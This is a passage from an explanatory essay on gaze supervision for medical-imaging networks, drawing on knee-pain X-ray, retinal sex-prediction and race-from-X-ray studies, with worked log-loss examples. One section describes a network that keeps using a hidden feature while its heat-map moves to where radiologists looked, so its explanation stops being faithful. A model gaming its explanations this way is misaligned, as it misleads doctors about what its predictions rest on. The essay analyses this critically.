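Pierson's network may be detecting damage to cartilage and the meniscus, which doctors normally assess with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). *Standard knee radiographs enable deep learning inference* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a network can infer this damage from X-rays in the same database. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because among the knees that also had MRI scores, Pierson's network explained 20 per cent of the variance in pain, while the MRI scores explained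 14 per cent.

Pierson and colleagues did not record anyone's gaze. Their published heat-map highlights the space between the bones and the area around it, which radiologists have good reason to examine. The study therefore shows that experts' grades leave out a useful signal, but it does not show that experts never look where that signal appears. A gaze reward depends on location, so it may not discourage the use of an unnoticed feature that lies where people look anyway.

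### Telling men's retinas from women's

Ophthalmologists had no reason to think they could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict sex, age, blood pressure and other characteristics. The AUC for sex was 0.97 in both test sets.

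The test patients were new, but they came from the same two sources as the training patients. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues then reached an AUC of 0.93 in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021). Their model was right on 78.6 per cent of photographs from an outside source, well above chance.

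A network that predicts sex could still be using some other difference between the men and women in its dataset. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, reduced this risk by matching men and women with diabetic eye disease for age, ethnicity, severity and blood sugar. Their better network still reached an AUC of 0.75. Poplin's reached 0.97, but confounds need not explain the gap, because Poplin's network learned from nearly 1.8 million images and this one from about 2,000.

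People can see some of the signal once they know what to look for. *Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries* reports that 26 ophthalmologists performed at chance when judging sex from these photographs, no better than people without their expertise. The researchers used a network to suggest differences and confirmed five of them on new images. Men's retinas had longer blood vessels with more branches and junctions, vessels that covered more of one quadrant, and a darker area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. After training on these features, the ophthalmologists did much better. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a simple statistical model that uses measurements such as the shape of the disc and the paths of the vessels, and reaches an AUC of 0.78 in young adults.

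What ophthalmologists look for therefore depends on what they have learned. Gaze recordings made before this training would probably have shown few fixations on some of these features. Recordings made afterwards might show more, although the retinas would be the same and the features just as informative.

### How the reward acts on a valid feature

The effect of gaze supervision on an overlooked feature follows in four steps:

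1. A feature can predict the correct answer reliably in new patients, whether or not people know about it.
2. People may not look at the feature, because they don't know that it matters, can't see it, or can take it in from a distance.
3. If a model uses the feature and its map shows this, the map differs from the fixation map and the loss rises.
4. The size of that increase depends on where people looked and not on how well the feature predicts, so the penalty discourages valid and spurious features alike.

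Step 3 is the weakest because it assumes that the feature lies away from the fixations and that the map shows the model's use of it. The first assumption may not hold for the knee signal. It is more likely to hold for a signal spread over the whole image, such as the breast texture that seems to let radiologists sense cancer without finding a lesion. A model that used this texture would have a diffuse map, which would match a radiologist's concentrated fixations poorly.

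### What the penalty costs

Suppose a model can use only one of two features. A visible feature, which radiologists look at, gives the right answer for 80 per cent of patients. A hidden feature, which they don't look at, gives it for 90 per cent. The model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence equals its accuracy. Its average log loss, a standard measure of error, is then:

Log loss = −*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*)

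where *q* is the accuracy. For the visible feature this is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609, or about 0.500. For the hidden feature it is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.325. Without gaze supervision, training favours the hidden feature by 0.175.

Now suppose training adds a gaze penalty to the loss when the model uses the hidden feature and its map shows this, but adds none when the model uses the visible feature. Once the penalty exceeds about 0.175, the less accurate visible feature gives the lower total loss. At a penalty of 0.20, the total loss is 0.500 with the visible feature and 0.525 with the hidden one. Training then favours a model that makes 200 mistakes per 1,000 patients over one that makes 100.

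A real network can usually combine features, which makes a valid one harder to remove. If the two features err independently, a calibrated model that uses both has a log loss of about 0.252. Dropping the hidden feature would raise the loss by 0.248, so removing it completely would take a larger penalty. A smaller penalty could still reduce the feature's weight.

Experts can also guide a model without making it pay for what they ignore. Pierson and colleagues trained their network to predict the radiologists' 19 measurements as well as the pain score:

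Loss = (error in pain)² + λ × Σ (error in a radiologist's measurement)²

The extra term rewards the network for learning the features that radiologists know about, but doesn't penalize it for learning others. It resembles the side task that Saab and colleagues used with gaze. Pierson and colleagues chose the weight λ by how well the network predicted pain, so they would have had no reason to keep the term if it made those predictions worse.

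How well gaze can guide a network also depends on what the network predicts. In the study of knee X-rays by Wang and colleagues, the network learned to reproduce a grade that radiologists assign, so radiologists' gaze was a sensible guide. It might be a worse guide for predicting pain, because radiologists who are grading an X-ray look for the signs that make up the grade.

### When the map moves and the computation does not

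The penalty applies to the model's map, which is calculated separately from the prediction. The model can therefore keep using the hidden feature while its map shifts to the region that people looked at. The table adds this third outcome to the two above.

| Penalty for a mismatched map | Uses visible feature | Uses hidden feature, map shows it | Uses hidden feature, map shows the gazed region |
|---|---|---|---|
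| 0 | 0.500 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 0.10 | 0.500 | 0.425 | 0.325 |
| 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.525 | 0.325 |

With any penalty above zero, the model in the last column has the lowest loss. Whether training finds that model depends on the network and on how the researchers calculate the map. Researchers have shown that a network's explanation maps can change greatly while its predictions stay the same.

In this outcome, the explanation is more plausible but less faithful than before. If the hidden feature is valid, patients still get the better predictions, but the explanation misleads doctors about what those predictions are based on. If the feature is a hospital token, the result is more dangerous, because a radiologist might have noticed the problem from the original map.

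Even without gaze supervision, a heat-map may not show what a prediction depends on. Poplin and colleagues got their best results by averaging ten large networks, but they made their heat-maps with separate, smaller networks trained only for that purpose. Ophthalmologists who didn't know which prediction a map belonged to found that the maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc. This is a useful clue to where the signal lies, but the maps came from different networks than the ones that scored 0.97.

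Even a map of the right network shows only a location, not which features the network used there. In Delavari and colleagues' 2025 study, the maps highlighted the centre of the retina in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The researchers suggest that diabetic eye disease may develop differently in the two sexes, but acknowledge that the maps can't show which features or lesions the network used. Testing their hypothesis requires a study that counts the lesions.

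Pierson and colleagues tied their main heat-map more closely to the prediction. They divided the X-ray into a 32 by 32 grid, covered each region in turn with a soft-edged patch of average brightness, and recorded how much the predicted pain changed. Such a map can highlight a region only if covering that region changes the network's output. However, the method shares the usual weaknesses of deletion tests and could miss a signal that appears in several places.

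### Why a hidden feature may deserve suspicion

Defenders of gaze supervision can reply that people often have good reason to ignore a feature. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* discusses the retinal and knee-pain findings alongside a more troubling one, that networks can recognise a patient's race from medical scans. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues first reported this in a 2021 preprint, *Reading Race*, and the team published the study in 2022 as *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues).

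The networks learned to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists can't do from the same images. In the preprint, networks trained on one collection of chest X-rays identified Black patients in another with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of at most 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61, so these obvious explanations did not account for the result. The networks could also recognise race from separate parts of the image and from coarse or fine detail alone.

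A network that recognises race could use it as a harmful shortcut in diagnosis. If Black patients at some hospitals are less likely to receive a particular diagnosis because of unequal care, the network can learn to repeat that pattern. Banerjee and colleagues warn that a radiologist looking at the same images would have no way to notice. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

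To see whether models pick up race while learning other tasks, the team trained a network to detect disease, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal features. The new layer achieved an AUC of 0.86. The disease network therefore carried information about race, but that doesn't show that its diagnoses depended on this information, just as looking at a word doesn't show that a reader relied on it.

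A gaze reward would offer little protection here. The race signal is present throughout the image, including the lungs, so a model could match a radiologist's fixations perfectly and still use it.

These findings also raise the possibility that the network in the knee study had partly learned to recognise Black patients, who report more pain. If so, holding its prediction constant would shrink the racial gap without revealing any damage in the knee. Pierson and colleagues checked for this. When they held race, income and education constant, the coefficient linking prediction to pain fell only slightly, from 0.94 to 0.83. The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group.

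Pierson and colleagues also made a more cautious estimate by removing all Black patients from the training data. The resulting network could not have learned to associate Black patients with pain, yet it still explained about a fifth of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but racially mixed data explained 4.9 times as much as the grade. Pierson and colleagues attribute the difference to features that a network can learn only from a diverse group of patients. Some of the difference could instead come from recognising race, although Banerjee and colleagues mention an earlier knee model that could not identify race at all.

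Hidden features can also be fragile. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues changed photographs too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network classify them differently. They relabelled each photograph with the network's wrong answer and trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures. The new network classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. The tiny alterations therefore contained patterns that predict what is in a photograph, even though people can't see them and a small change can reverse them. A pattern like this in an X-ray might be valid and still disappear when a hospital buys a new scanner.

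The penalty can also help. Suppose the hidden feature is a token that gives the right answer for 90 per cent of patients at the training hospital but 50 per cent elsewhere, while the visible feature gives it for 80 per cent everywhere. The training losses are the same as before. If a penalty of 0.20 makes the model switch to the visible feature, accuracy at other hospitals rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

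Switching therefore gains 30 percentage points if the hidden feature is spurious and loses 10 if it is valid. With no other evidence, the penalty improves accuracy on average if the probability that the feature is valid is below 75 per cent. Someone who knows that a collection is full of tokens but cannot test for them could reasonably use the penalty, provided that the model switches features and doesn't just change its map.

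### Telling valid features from spurious ones

The easiest test is usually to try the model on outside data. A feature that exists only because of how one hospital takes its X-rays should stop working elsewhere, and *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* attributes the poor performance of many models on new collections to shortcuts of this kind. Pierson and colleagues trained their network on patients from four of the study's five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. On average, the network explained 13 per cent of the variance in pain, compared with 10 per cent for the grade, and 31 per cent of the racial gap, compared with 7 per cent for the grade.

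*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that predictions of age and sex from heart ultrasound carried over to other institutions, while predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well. Its experiments suggest that the network was predicting race from known confounders.

A signal can hold up across hospitals and still be the wrong basis for a diagnosis if the same inequality in care exists at all of them. The signal for race in chest X-rays, for example, carried over almost perfectly. Researchers also need to check whether a feature predicts disease among patients of the same race, as Pierson and colleagues did for pain.

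Changing the image shows whether the model depends on a feature. For example, researchers could digitally darken the area around the optic disc in retinal photographs of women. If the network then becomes more likely to classify the photographs as men's, it uses the brightness of that area, even if its map does not highlight it.

Changing the patient's condition tests whether the feature marks something real that doctors can treat. If eligibility for knee replacement still required severe pain but used the network's prediction instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified would rise from 11 to 22 per cent. Pierson and colleagues call this analysis speculative because they did not observe how doctors decide who gets surgery. Their study also could not assess how using the prediction would affect patients. A trial could randomly assign patients with severe pain, a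 low grade and a high predicted severity to early surgery or usual care. If surgery relieved pain much more than usual care, the network would probably have found treatable damage. If it didn't, the signal might still be real but reflect a problem that surgery can't fix.

Researchers can test a feature against what happens to patients after the image is taken. Among patients with the same pain at the start, a prediction one standard deviation worse was associated with 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits. If 30 per cent of patients with an average prediction later had severe pain, about 39 per cent of those with the worse prediction would. The network also predicted which knees would later get a worse grade from radiologists, though this effect was small. Hardship unrelated to the knee could also contribute to later pain, so follow-up data are more convincing when researchers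 also compare patients in similar circumstances.

Predictions of sex don't need this kind of follow-up because the correct answer is already known. The useful evidence is that researchers named specific differences, confirmed them on new images and taught people to see them.

Outside data can also help researchers decide whether to use a gaze penalty and how large to make it. They can train the model with several values of λ and compare the results at a hospital whose data was not used in training. In the two-feature example, a penalty large enough to change which feature the model uses would lower accuracy there from 90 to 80 per cent if the hidden feature were valid, and raise it from 50 to 80 per cent if the feature were a token. If accuracy stayed the same while the map moved to the lungs, the researchers would have reason to suspect that only the map had changed, and could check by covering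 the hidden feature.
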